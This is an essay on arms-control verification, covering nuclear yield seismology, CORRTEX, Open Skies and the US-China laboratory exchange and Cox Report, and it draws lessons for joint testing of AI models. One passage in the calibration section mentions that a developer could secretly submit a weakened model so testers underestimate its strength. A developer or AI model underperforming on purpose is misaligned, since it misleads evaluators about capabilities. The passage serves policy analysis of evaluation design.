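Governments were comparing permitted access with outside observation long before they had AI models to test. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, although distant seismographs already recorded every large test. In 1992 Western countries and former members of the Soviet bloc signed the Open Skies treaty, which let them photograph each other from the air. The largest of them already had spy satellites. Both agreements are documented well enough to estimate how much permitted access added to outside observation.

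### Measuring Soviet explosions from abroad

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said they were complying in the meantime.

The United States planned to check this mainly with seismographs outside the Soviet Union. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain the method. Analysts measure the first waves to arrive at many stations and average them into a magnitude, M. They then work out the yield, q, in kilotons from

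M = A + B log q + bias

A and B come from past explosions of known yield. The bias term corrects for the rock under the test site. Nevada lies over hot rock that weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well, so the same bomb produces a stronger seismic signal in Kazakhstan. The Americans knew the error could be large because they had exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

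An error of e in the bias multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(e/B). In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. Suppose B is 0.8 and the right correction is 0.4. Applying half of it leaves an error of 0.2, and 10^(0.2/0.8) is about 1.8, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 267.

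Those inputs are invented because the United States kept its values of A and B secret, but the result resembles the actual dispute. People who believed the Soviets were cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. The American government still accused Moscow of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s.

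The correction mattered for more than compliance, because a mistake about the rock in Nevada and Kazakhstan could lead Americans to misjudge the Soviet arsenal. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (Sykes, 1987), the same seismologist argued that Americans had generally overestimated the yields of Soviet weapons.

Seismic estimates also contained random error, which officials described as a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might really have been 300. But van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower and was equally likely to be measured at 600 or higher, so a state that cheated could not control whether the error hid the violation or exaggerated it.

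Analysts could also reduce random error by using several types of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z)

Averaging the yield estimates from two methods, each uncertain by a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and averaging three reduces it to 1.5. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every measurement from the same site. To remove that bias, the analysts needed to know the yield of at least one Soviet explosion.

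### A cable beside the bomb

Ronald Reagan wanted to replace distant measurement with an American on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, and instruments measure its remaining length over a few thousandths of a second. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

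CORRTEX also depends on assumptions about how rock behaves, though it sounds more direct than a seismograph in Norway. For a bomb near the 150-kiloton limit, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, analysts' estimates averaged 110 kilotons when they used 4.5 milliseconds of data and 60 kilotons when they used 3.7 milliseconds. They chose the better window from experience with similar rock, and they would have had less experience with the rock in Kazakhstan. The administration claimed that CORRTEX would be accurate there to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions larger than 50 kilotons in familiar types of rock.

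In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva to break the deadlock over verification. They proposed testing the rival methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would explode one device at its own site while both teams measured it with their own equipment. A photograph in the centre's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows Air Force staff securing 130,000 pounds of American CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Kazakhstan.

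Several dozen Soviet scientists attended the Nevada test on 17 August 1988, and the result embarrassed their American hosts. CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismographs had measured 140, the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test had been legal, and they were probably right, because the CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by well under the method's stated margin of error. They had not always given the Soviet Union the same benefit of the doubt when its tests produced readings above 150.

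The second explosion followed in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (1989) used two types of seismic wave to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Seismology thus did well on both tests, which agrees with the conclusion of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, quoted by van der Vink and Paine, that on-site measurement would not be much better than well-calibrated seismic measurement.

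### What the experiment added

The on-site measurement of the Kazakhstan test was valuable mainly for calibrating seismographs, which were already nearly as good. Having measured the yield themselves, the Americans could work out the bias for that site and correct every earlier recording from the same rock. One day's measurement could therefore improve years of stored data. The Soviet Union carried out about 278 underground explosions between 1976 and 1990, though not all of them were in Kazakhstan.

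Even a rough CORRTEX measurement could help. If CORRTEX overstated the Kazakhstan yield by 30%, the estimated bias would be off by 0.8 × log 1.3, or about 0.09, less than half the 0.2 error in the earlier example. Measuring several explosions would be better, because each has its own random seismic error.

Moscow also supplied the yields of five past tests. These were claims rather than American measurements, but Moscow would have had difficulty lying, because any invented yield had to fit both the seismic recordings the United States already held and the pattern set by the one explosion it had measured. The outside record made the official disclosure more believable, and the disclosure in turn made the outside record more accurate. Under the formula for marginal intelligence value, the two together were therefore worth more than the sum of their separate values.

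The United States could have had much of this information earlier and without a cable. The original treaty provided for an exchange of yields after ratification, but the United States did not seek ratification in time, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988. By then the two sides had argued for twelve years about a number that a few honest disclosures might have settled.

Van der Vink and Paine blame American officials who opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests and found the argument useful. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned on the issue and had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site in 1986. But a former Pentagon official made much the same claim in 1988, writing that colleagues who wanted to slow progress towards a ban saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. The method needs a prepared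 hole beside a known bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test, and discussing it took time away from the monitoring that a complete ban would require.

### Restricting the equipment and the data

A cable ten metres from a nuclear weapon could also be used for spying, because it can pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, which may contain clues to the weapon's design. The two governments' 1990 verification protocol therefore let the host examine the visitors' equipment and block signals not needed to measure the yield. On the day of the Kazakhstan test, the White House praised the "nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX in a statement preserved by the Reagan Library (1988), but it had an incentive to do so because it was trying to persuade the Soviet Union to accept the method for routine use.

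The host still had to reveal more than the bomb's yield. Van der Vink and Paine note that CORRTEX was accurate only if the visitors knew the surrounding rock in detail and the host followed strict rules about where it placed the bomb. The same information would also have improved seismic estimates.

Visitors' equipment can also be sensitive. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and Moscow accepted. After the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, Washington decided that its controls on technology exports prevented it from supplying the instruments, and it withdrew the offer because it worried about what the Soviets could learn from them.

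The oddest restriction was the US government's refusal to release the official yield of the Kazakhstan explosion or the five past yields. A Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said that his side had suggested publishing the data and the Americans had refused. An American negotiator said only that the two sides had never agreed to release it. Both governments had the figures, so the secrecy mainly affected independent seismologists who wanted to check official claims.

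In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of the more recent ones, and its measurements matched the published yields to within 30%, the accuracy that Washington claimed for CORRTEX. Four tests are a small sample, but the measurements were made from far away, without a cable or a treaty visit.

### Photographs from the air

Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air, and the Soviet Union rejected the idea as spying. George H. W. Bush signed a version of it, the Open Skies Treaty, in 1992. The treaty came into force in 2002 and had 34 members by early 2020, according to Code and Dagger's *US Pushing New Boundaries in Open Skies Flights Over Russia* (2020). The State Department told the same website in July 2017 that various countries had made 1,377 flights.

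The treaty required members to inspect and certify every aircraft and its sensors before use. It limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Officials from the observed country flew on board to check that the crew kept to the agreed route and equipment. That country received the images, and other members could obtain copies.

In early 2016 Russia asked to fly over the United States with a new digital sensor on a Tupolev Tu-154. Admiral Cecil Haney, who led US Strategic Command, told Congress he was worried about what another nation could learn about critical infrastructure. A week later Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the amount of data and its later processing would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on infrastructure, bases and ports (RFE/RL, 2016). He also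 said it would give Russia "a significant advantage" (Defense News, *Pentagon Official Decries Russian Flights Over US*, 2016).

The resolution limit still applied to the new sensor, so Russia was not entitled to sharper pictures. Stewart objected to properties that the limit did not cover. A digital sensor could collect more data than film, and analysts could process the data more easily. The negotiators had not restricted what a computer could later do with thousands of photographs. The new sensor also recorded near-infrared light as well as red, green and blue, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that defended the treaty.

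Other evidence made the request look less alarming. Inside Defense reported that the US military was fitting the same type of sensor to many of its own aircraft. Haney told the same hearing that Russia's interest in newer equipment did not surprise him and that he respected the treaty's transparency. When a congressman later asked whether the flights were a significant concern for American nuclear forces, an Air Force general said they were a problem for security and a Navy admiral said they were not, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

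### Did the flights add anything to satellites?

Defenders of the treaty replied that Russia could already see these places from space. Russia had its own satellites, and from 2014 an American company operated a commercial satellite that could show details of about 31 centimetres, almost exactly the treaty's limit. Ports, power stations and air bases are large and do not move, so Russia could get pictures of them without flying a Tupolev overhead.

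Aircraft can fly below high cloud, approach from a useful angle and photograph a long strip of country in one flight, while a satellite has to follow its orbit. Russia also knew that nobody had altered or withheld the pictures from its own flights, which it could not assume about images bought from an American company. But the host knew when an aircraft was coming and could cover or move anything small.

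Stewart and Haney publicly described what Russia could collect from the flights, but not how much of it Russia could have collected without them. Stewart told Congress in 2015 that he would prefer to discuss his worries in a closed session, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015). He may have had better evidence than he could give in public.

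Senator Tom Cotton made a more useful version of the case when he asked General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether Russia gained more from the flights because American satellites were better. Dunford called that argument compelling in the exchange, which the Washington Free Beacon's *Dunford* reproduced. The argument compares what each state could already see with its own satellites. The state with worse satellites learns more from the same photographs, so one side can benefit more from an agreement even when both have the same rights under it.

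The argument holds for the two members it compares, but the treaty had 34. Latvia and Estonia, for example, had no spy satellites. The flights gave such countries pictures of Russian forces that they could analyse themselves, instead of having to accept an American summary. Members could also discuss the images openly without revealing what a secret satellite could see. If Washington counted only new facts reaching American intelligence, it would find the treaty worth very little, but its allies could reasonably value it much more.

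On the available evidence, the flights were probably of modest use to Russia. Nobody has published an example of an important American site that Russia discovered or understood only through Open Skies, though Russia would not have publicized such a success.

### The American withdrawal

Russia also limited flights over Moscow, over Kaliningrad (its heavily armed territory on the Baltic) and near its border with Georgia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taking Stock of the Treaty on Open Skies*. In June 2017 the United States declared Russia in violation of the treaty. It planned to restrict Russian flights over Hawaii in return. Dunford said the treaty should not stay in place if Russia was not complying, though he preferred to bring Russia back into compliance.

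The Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect that November. The administration cited the Russian restrictions and said that Russia was using the images to plan attacks on infrastructure. European allies regretted the decision and stayed in the treaty. Russia then asked them to promise not to pass images to the United States, was not satisfied with the answer, and left in December 2021.

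The American withdrawal ended Russian flights over the United States, but Russia could still photograph American bases in Europe for another year. The United States could no longer fly over Russia and had to rely on its satellites, which it had always considered better than the flights. Its allies lost more when Russia also left, because they could no longer fly over the country they most wanted to watch.

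### Why such deals are rare

The dispute over Open Skies illustrates the problem that *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) considers the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that the other side is complying, but the same access may show them how to attack it or compete with it. If no level of access can confirm compliance without revealing too much, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even if both would save money by disarming.

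Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes the effort if it doesn't succeed. S is the benefit of the deal that the cheating state would lose, G is how much better off it would be succeeding than being punished, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, the right-hand side is 5 and τ must be at least 0.44. If the other state can already detect cheating that often with satellites and spies, it does not need inspectors, and the two can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal.

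If satellites and spies detect only 20% of cheating, the first state has to open itself to inspection. Access then also has an upper limit, beyond which the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has seen than by keeping the agreement. If that limit is 40%, no level works, because the deal needs at least 44%. An instrument that reveals fewer unrelated secrets might raise the limit to 60%, and any level between 44% and 60% would then work.

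Coe and Vaynman find such an instrument in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. American engineers later devised a sensor for the exit of a Soviet missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Both sides accepted inspection on that basis.

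Iraq had no such solution in the 1990s. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff in the office that hid his weapons programmes, which also protected him from assassination. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq blocked inspections that would have shown it had nothing left to hide because they might also have shown its enemies how to overthrow Saddam.

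### Testing the argument on the two cases

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the 1988 experiment or the Open Skies flights, but the nuclear tests fit their model fairly well. The two states first relied on outside monitoring. When Washington decided this was not accurate enough, the two states found an on-site method that revealed little besides the yield, and ratification followed.

The model explains less well why Washington made that decision. The monitoring had not become worse. American analysts had used too small a correction, and officials who disliked further limits on testing had made the uncertainty look as bad as possible. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic quarrels over verification are hard to settle mainly because thorough inspection is dangerous. But this quarrel continued although the Soviet Union had offered to stop testing altogether and had begun to accept foreign seismic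 stations, which exposed few secrets, on its territory. A government may not want the agreement that better monitoring would make possible.

Open Skies is a weaker test because the treaty did not limit any weapons, so the photographs did not have to reveal any particular violation. The model can explain the American withdrawal in three ways, but it cannot show which was decisive. Better Russian sensors could have made the flights too revealing for Washington, or Russian restrictions could have made them too uninformative. American satellites had also improved so much that Washington may not have needed the flights.

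### Calibration and AI models

The most promising lesson for AI is that one supervised measurement can improve many unsupervised ones. American testers can question a closed Chinese model through its public service, but the service's safeguards and limits may lower the model's scores. If Beijing let them test one such model without those restrictions, they could compare the results to estimate how much public testing understates the model's abilities. They could then apply a similar correction to other models from the same developer.

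The correction would not last as long as the one for Kazakhstan, because a developer may change its safeguards with every release, while the rock under a test site changes very slowly. Cheating would also be easier. A developer could spoil the calibration by secretly submitting a weakened model, since the testers would take its poor score for the model's full strength. A Soviet official could not have spoiled the Kazakhstan calibration by choosing a smaller bomb, because analysts needed only to know the yield of whatever exploded.

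Joint AI tests can also borrow the practice of limiting the instrument. The factory sensor and the restricted cable let visitors settle an agreed question without learning most of the rest. Testers who leave with a count of solved tasks, but no transcripts, work under a similar rule. Open Skies suggests that such rules should cover what visitors may keep and how they may process it. A permitted record can reveal more as analytical tools improve, and AI testers' tools improve faster than aerial cameras did.

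Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. A trusted institute could test a rival's model on private tasks and announce the result without showing either government the other's secrets. But each government would have to believe that the other had not recruited anyone inside the institute, and the United States' use of UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq in the 1990s is a reason for doubt.

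The comparison with AI testing is weakest on what the measurement gives away. Nobody can build a warhead from a yield figure of 113 kilotons, but a model's answers can help to train another model, and the questions can expose the tester's private methods to whoever runs the machine. The visitors to a joint AI test can take home only a score, but producing it creates thousands of pages of text that someone has to guard.

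AI also has no equivalent of the seismograph. Every large underground explosion sends waves around the world, so in 1988 the Americans were correcting estimates of events they already knew about. A model that a developer trains and uses only internally may produce no signal that outsiders can record. Calibration would improve American estimates of the Chinese models that American testers can reach, but it would not reveal the existence of others.

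## Finding the source of a leak: American nuclear laboratories, China and the Cox Report

Rock from a nuclear test site helped American analysts study Chinese explosions as well as Soviet ones. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gave a talk in China in 1980 and agreed to return only if he could see Lop Nur, where China tested its bombs. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that Agnew walked through the tunnels, told his hosts he was interested in geology and, with their permission, took home some drilled rock for Los Alamos to analyse. American weapons scientists and intelligence staff went on to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what they learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later allowed the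 United States to estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

Scientific contact had given the United States some useful intelligence. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of exploiting the same kind of contact to learn American secrets, and the intelligence agencies tried to work out how China had made its advances.

### The exchange of the 1990s

The early contacts ended in the late 1980s. In February 1994 six senior officials from China's nuclear complex toured the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. In January 1995, with Washington's approval, the directors of the three laboratories proposed a programme of joint work to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the academy accepted. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's part of the programme, describes it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange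 Program* as an unofficial exchange between scientists that both governments watched closely.

The scientists worked on export controls, atmospheric modelling and ways to verify a nuclear test ban. They also worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, so that nobody could remove plutonium or enriched uranium unnoticed. The main project was a model storage room, which opened in July 1998 at an institute outside Beijing. China provided the room, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Each country paid its own costs. At its peak the programme employed the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

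Marco Di Capua, who handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, gives the fullest account of the safeguards in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University collection by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999). Officials from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and the White House approved every subject in advance. Chinese visitors stayed out of the fenced areas where staff did classified work, except for protocol visits to the director's office. Counterintelligence officers checked the visitors' backgrounds, briefed American scientists before trips to China and questioned them afterwards. The Americans travelled as a group with their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese.

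China had secrets to protect too. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mines, to help analysts tell them from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests refused because the data might help someone work out the yields of past explosions. This was a reasonable worry after the calibration in Kazakhstan.

### The charges

The House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox in June 1998 to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. In October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. It finished a classified report in January 1999 and published a censored version on 25 May. Physics Today (1999) reported that about 300 pages remained secret.

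By then the intelligence agencies had published their own findings. The table compares the committee's charges, as Johnston and colleagues quote them, with the agencies' conclusions in the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*.

| Question | Cox committee, May 1999 | Intelligence agencies, April 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| What did China obtain? | Classified information on seven warheads, including all those on American ballistic missiles | At least basic design information on several modern weapons; the full extent is unknown |
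| How would China use it? | In its next generation of weapons | More likely to inform its own designs than to copy American ones |
| How much did it help? | It saved years of effort and put China's design information "on a par with our own" | It "probably accelerated" future weapons, with no apparent effect on deployed forces |

The committee also criticised the laboratory exchange. It wrote that senior Chinese weapons scientists had visited the laboratories to collect intelligence, and that meetings and conferences let China approach American scientists outside the official sessions. Di Capua takes this to mean that the exchange was a "pipeline" for nuclear secrets, but the passage he quotes describes chances to recruit people and collect information, and does not identify a secret that passed through the exchange. This weaker charge is difficult to refute, since almost any meeting between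 scientists creates such chances.

One of the committee's complaints was fair. The US government had never properly weighed the risks of these exchanges against their benefits.

### "Cannot be determined"

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, appointed Robert Walpole in February 1999 to assess the damage. Walpole assembled analysts from the intelligence agencies and the FBI, along with weapons designers from the laboratories. He asked them to distinguish between what they knew, what they did not know, what they could not know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience.

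The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), published on 21 April, attributes China's technical advances to information from six sources:

- espionage
- contact with American and other foreign scientists
- conferences and publications
- unauthorised disclosures in the media
- declassified American weapons information
- China's own development work

The next sentence reads: "The relative contribution of each cannot be determined."

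In the same document, the agencies did state that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its programme, by helping it concentrate on promising designs and avoid poor ones. They could not determine how much espionage had contributed compared with the other five sources. Given Walpole's instructions, the word "cannot" was presumably deliberate. According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), a senior intelligence official told reporters that the experts did not know whether China had acquired secret documents or had picked up classified information from American scientists' slips at conferences. The agencies therefore did not rule out scientific contact as a source of the leak.

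A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. The panel also said the government should separately assess its contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. According to the Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*, the panel warned that concern about secrets should not obscure the value of these contacts for weapons safety, command and control, and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

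In June the Carnegie Endowment (1999) wrote that the assessment had been lost in a "political firestorm". In December the Stanford critics tried to revive its more cautious conclusions. In his chapter, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky objected that the Cox committee discussed only thefts and never tried to establish what China had learned from public sources or discovered for itself. He also doubted that China could field a new warhead based on stolen information without testing it, and China had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests.

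Panofsky was right about the missing comparison, although the unpublished pages may have contained evidence he could not see. Neither he nor Di Capua was disinterested. Panofsky had helped China plan its first large particle accelerator, and Di Capua's laboratory took part in the exchange he was defending. Di Capua knew the programme well, so his claim that no discussion came close to helping Chinese weapons is useful testimony, but an outside investigator would want to check it against records.

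### Why the credit is hard to divide

Leaks are hard to trace partly because the same fact can reach a country by several routes. A Chinese designer might learn from a stolen document, a careless remark at a conference or an American magazine that a certain shape of warhead works. If all three reached him, stopping any one would not have kept the fact from him. An investigator who later finds the stolen document may attribute everything the designer knew to the theft.

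Published material can make stolen material usable, even when it contains no secrets itself. The Stanford critics noted that weapons laboratories' computer programs contain many numbers fitted to particular tests and are specialised to the people who use them. A thief would need to know a good deal of physics to make sense of such a program, and much of that physics is in textbooks and journals.

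These problems would remain even if the investigator had perfect records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would need ten years to design a small warhead by itself, seven with only stolen information or only open publications, and six with both. The two sources together save four years, but if China had both, losing either one would add only one year. Each source therefore seems to be worth one year, which leaves two of the four years unexplained.

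Now suppose that neither source saves any time alone, but the two together still save four years. Removing either one would delay China by all four years, so the separate contributions add up to eight. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each source adds over every order in which the sources could arrive. It credits each source with two years in both examples. This divides the credit fairly, but it is a poor guide for an official deciding whether to close a channel, because closing it would delay China by one year in the first example and by four in the second. The official needs to know the channel's marginal value, which is the time it saves China given everything else China has.

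The recipient's own research is the hardest part to observe. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos during the exchange, argues that Americans exaggerate the role of theft because they underestimate Chinese scientists. China lost Soviet help around 1960, exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964 and tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. Such a programme might well have designed a smaller warhead unaided, but its early success does not show that it did, and the laboratory notebooks that might settle the question are in China.

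Supporters of engagement face the same problem when they credit it with restraining China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, Bill Clinton said on 7 April 1999 that China had "only marginally" increased its deployed nuclear threat in 15 years, partly because of American engagement. Hecker credits cooperation with helping to make China a responsible nuclear state. Either man may be right, but China might have shown the same restraint for its own reasons, and there is no way to test this.

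### The search for a suspect

The criminal investigation went wrong in a way that planners of a joint AI test should try to avoid. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a classified Chinese document that referred to design information on the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. The Department of Energy assembled weapons designers and intelligence analysts to decide what China had learned. They recorded their conclusions in nine points on two pages, dated 8 September 1995.

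The Department of Justice's *The Bellows Report* (2000) reviewed what happened next. Censors removed much of the technical detail, but its chapter on the origins of the case, *The Predicate*, makes the main mistake clear. The designers agreed that China had obtained secret information and that this had helped its programme, but they thought China might have made the advances they saw in its weapons on its own. The Energy Department's intelligence office gave the FBI a different account, at a briefing without a weapons designer present, and never handed over the two pages. The FBI then spent years investigating "the wrong crime".

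The designers believed that the lost information, though secret, had circulated widely within the American nuclear weapons establishment. The leak could have come from the Energy Department, the Defense Department or contractors at many sites. But investigators concentrated on Los Alamos and settled on a physicist there, Wen Ho Lee, as the most logical suspect. Of the employees they identified who had access to the information and had traveled to China, they investigated only Lee and his wife. The espionage case against Lee collapsed, and he left jail in 2000, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

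The investigators had asked the laboratories for records of Chinese visitors and of staff travel to China. This was a sensible place to start, but it would miss anyone who leaked information without meeting Chinese scientists, such as a contractor who mailed a document from Virginia. The records were also poor, because the Energy Department had not required its offices to keep permanent records of foreign travel during that period.

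The surviving dates partly clear the exchange of the 1990s. According to Prindle, its workshops began in the 1996 fiscal year, which started on 1 October 1995. The designers had finished assessing the W-88 leak three weeks earlier, so the workshops cannot have caused it. These dates are better evidence than anyone's assurance that the discussions were harmless, but they do not rule out the Chinese visit of February 1994 or the looser contacts of the 1980s as the leak's source, or show that the workshops never leaked anything else.

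### What ended in 1999

The exchange stopped before the intelligence agencies had finished their assessment. In January the White House released some of the Cox committee's conclusions. In February the Chinese test institute told the Americans that joint work on verifying the test ban would have to wait for a better time. Another institute postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, pulled out of a meeting at Sandia, telling his hosts that a Chinese official's presence would only inflame passions. Further Chinese cancellations followed.

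The two sides had just planned to use one of the techniques from the demonstration at a Chinese nuclear fuel factory, rehearse an inspection under the test ban, and discuss how to verify a halt in the production of bomb material. They had also identified seismic work they could do with the institute that had refused in 1996, which suggests that the earlier contact had made the institute less wary.

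The United States also lost a source of information. The American embassy in Beijing had described a 1997 workshop on export controls as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists had travelled 28 hours to attend. From conversations like these, the Americans learned who ran the Chinese programme, what worried those people and how they dealt with their own government, though such conversations can't replace a spy in the design office.

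The loss is easy to exaggerate, because the exchange was small and had completed only one major project. Some cooperation on civilian nuclear security survived or resumed, and in 2016 the two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Hecker and Brandt, 2026) also describes work by American universities and laboratories with Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020. But resuming exchanges between the weapons laboratories was still a sensitive subject in 2014. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reported after a meeting in July that official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down because of the wider rivalry between the two countries, and that experts now meet unofficially.

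### Records for a joint AI test

A joint AI test would probably face the same accusation the first time a Chinese model made an unexpected advance. Finding no evidence of a leak would be little defence if the records were too poor to contain any. Let p be the probability that the test leaked something important, and d the probability that an inquiry would detect such a leak. If the inquiry finds nothing, and never mistakes an innocent exchange for a leak, the probability of a leak falls to

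p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability that the exchange leaked secrets, p, is 20%. If the records are so thin that an inquiry would have only a 10% chance of detecting a leak, d, then finding nothing lowers p to about 18%. If good records raise d to 80%, the same result lowers p to about 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why the exchange's defenders found it so difficult to clear it of suspicion in 1999.

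Most importantly, before the test begins, each government should write down what it thinks the other already knows about the model and the test methods, and keep dated copies of the relevant public papers. It could also guard against later accusations by publishing cryptographic hashes of its own research notes, as Anthropic did with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. If American officials then accused China of taking an elicitation technique from the test, China could produce an earlier note that described the technique and matched a published hash. The notes would need to include working results, because otherwise a government could hash a list of every technique it could imagine. If a government refused to reveal its notes, that would prove little, since they might contain other secrets.

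During the test, the two sides should log every prompt, reply, hint and change to the tools, and record who saw them. Computers can log queries far more completely than anyone could record a conversation between physicists. Each government could store the parts it was entitled to see and exchange hashes of them, so that neither could later alter its copy undetected. Meetings and dinners are harder to document, but staff can at least note who attended and which technical subjects came up.

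A good log could mislead investigators, because they tend to look where the records are. Each government should therefore also list everyone outside the joint test who had the same information, including contractors and the developer's own staff, and the dates they received it. In June 1995, Energy Department investigators planned to do much of this. They would trace each stage of the warhead's design, find the documents that contained the lost information and identify everyone with access to them. The Department of Justice called the plan "well conceived" but found that nobody had followed it.

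Testers could also mark their material by putting a harmless invented name in the version of a task used in the joint test and nowhere else. If a Chinese model later reproduced the name, investigators would know which version had leaked. The testers would have to keep the joint version off every other system, or the name would not show that the leak came from the test. Marking would also miss general ideas, which an engineer could learn from a test and use without copying the text. In 1999 the intelligence agencies thought China had probably used American information in a similar way, to guide its own designs.

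The agreement should settle who would investigate a suspected leak and what would happen to testing in the meantime. Technical experts should give their written findings, including any disagreements, directly to the investigators. The governments could suspend only the kind of test under suspicion for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while investigators produced a first report. Either government could still withdraw immediately, but it would be doing so before anyone had checked the records.
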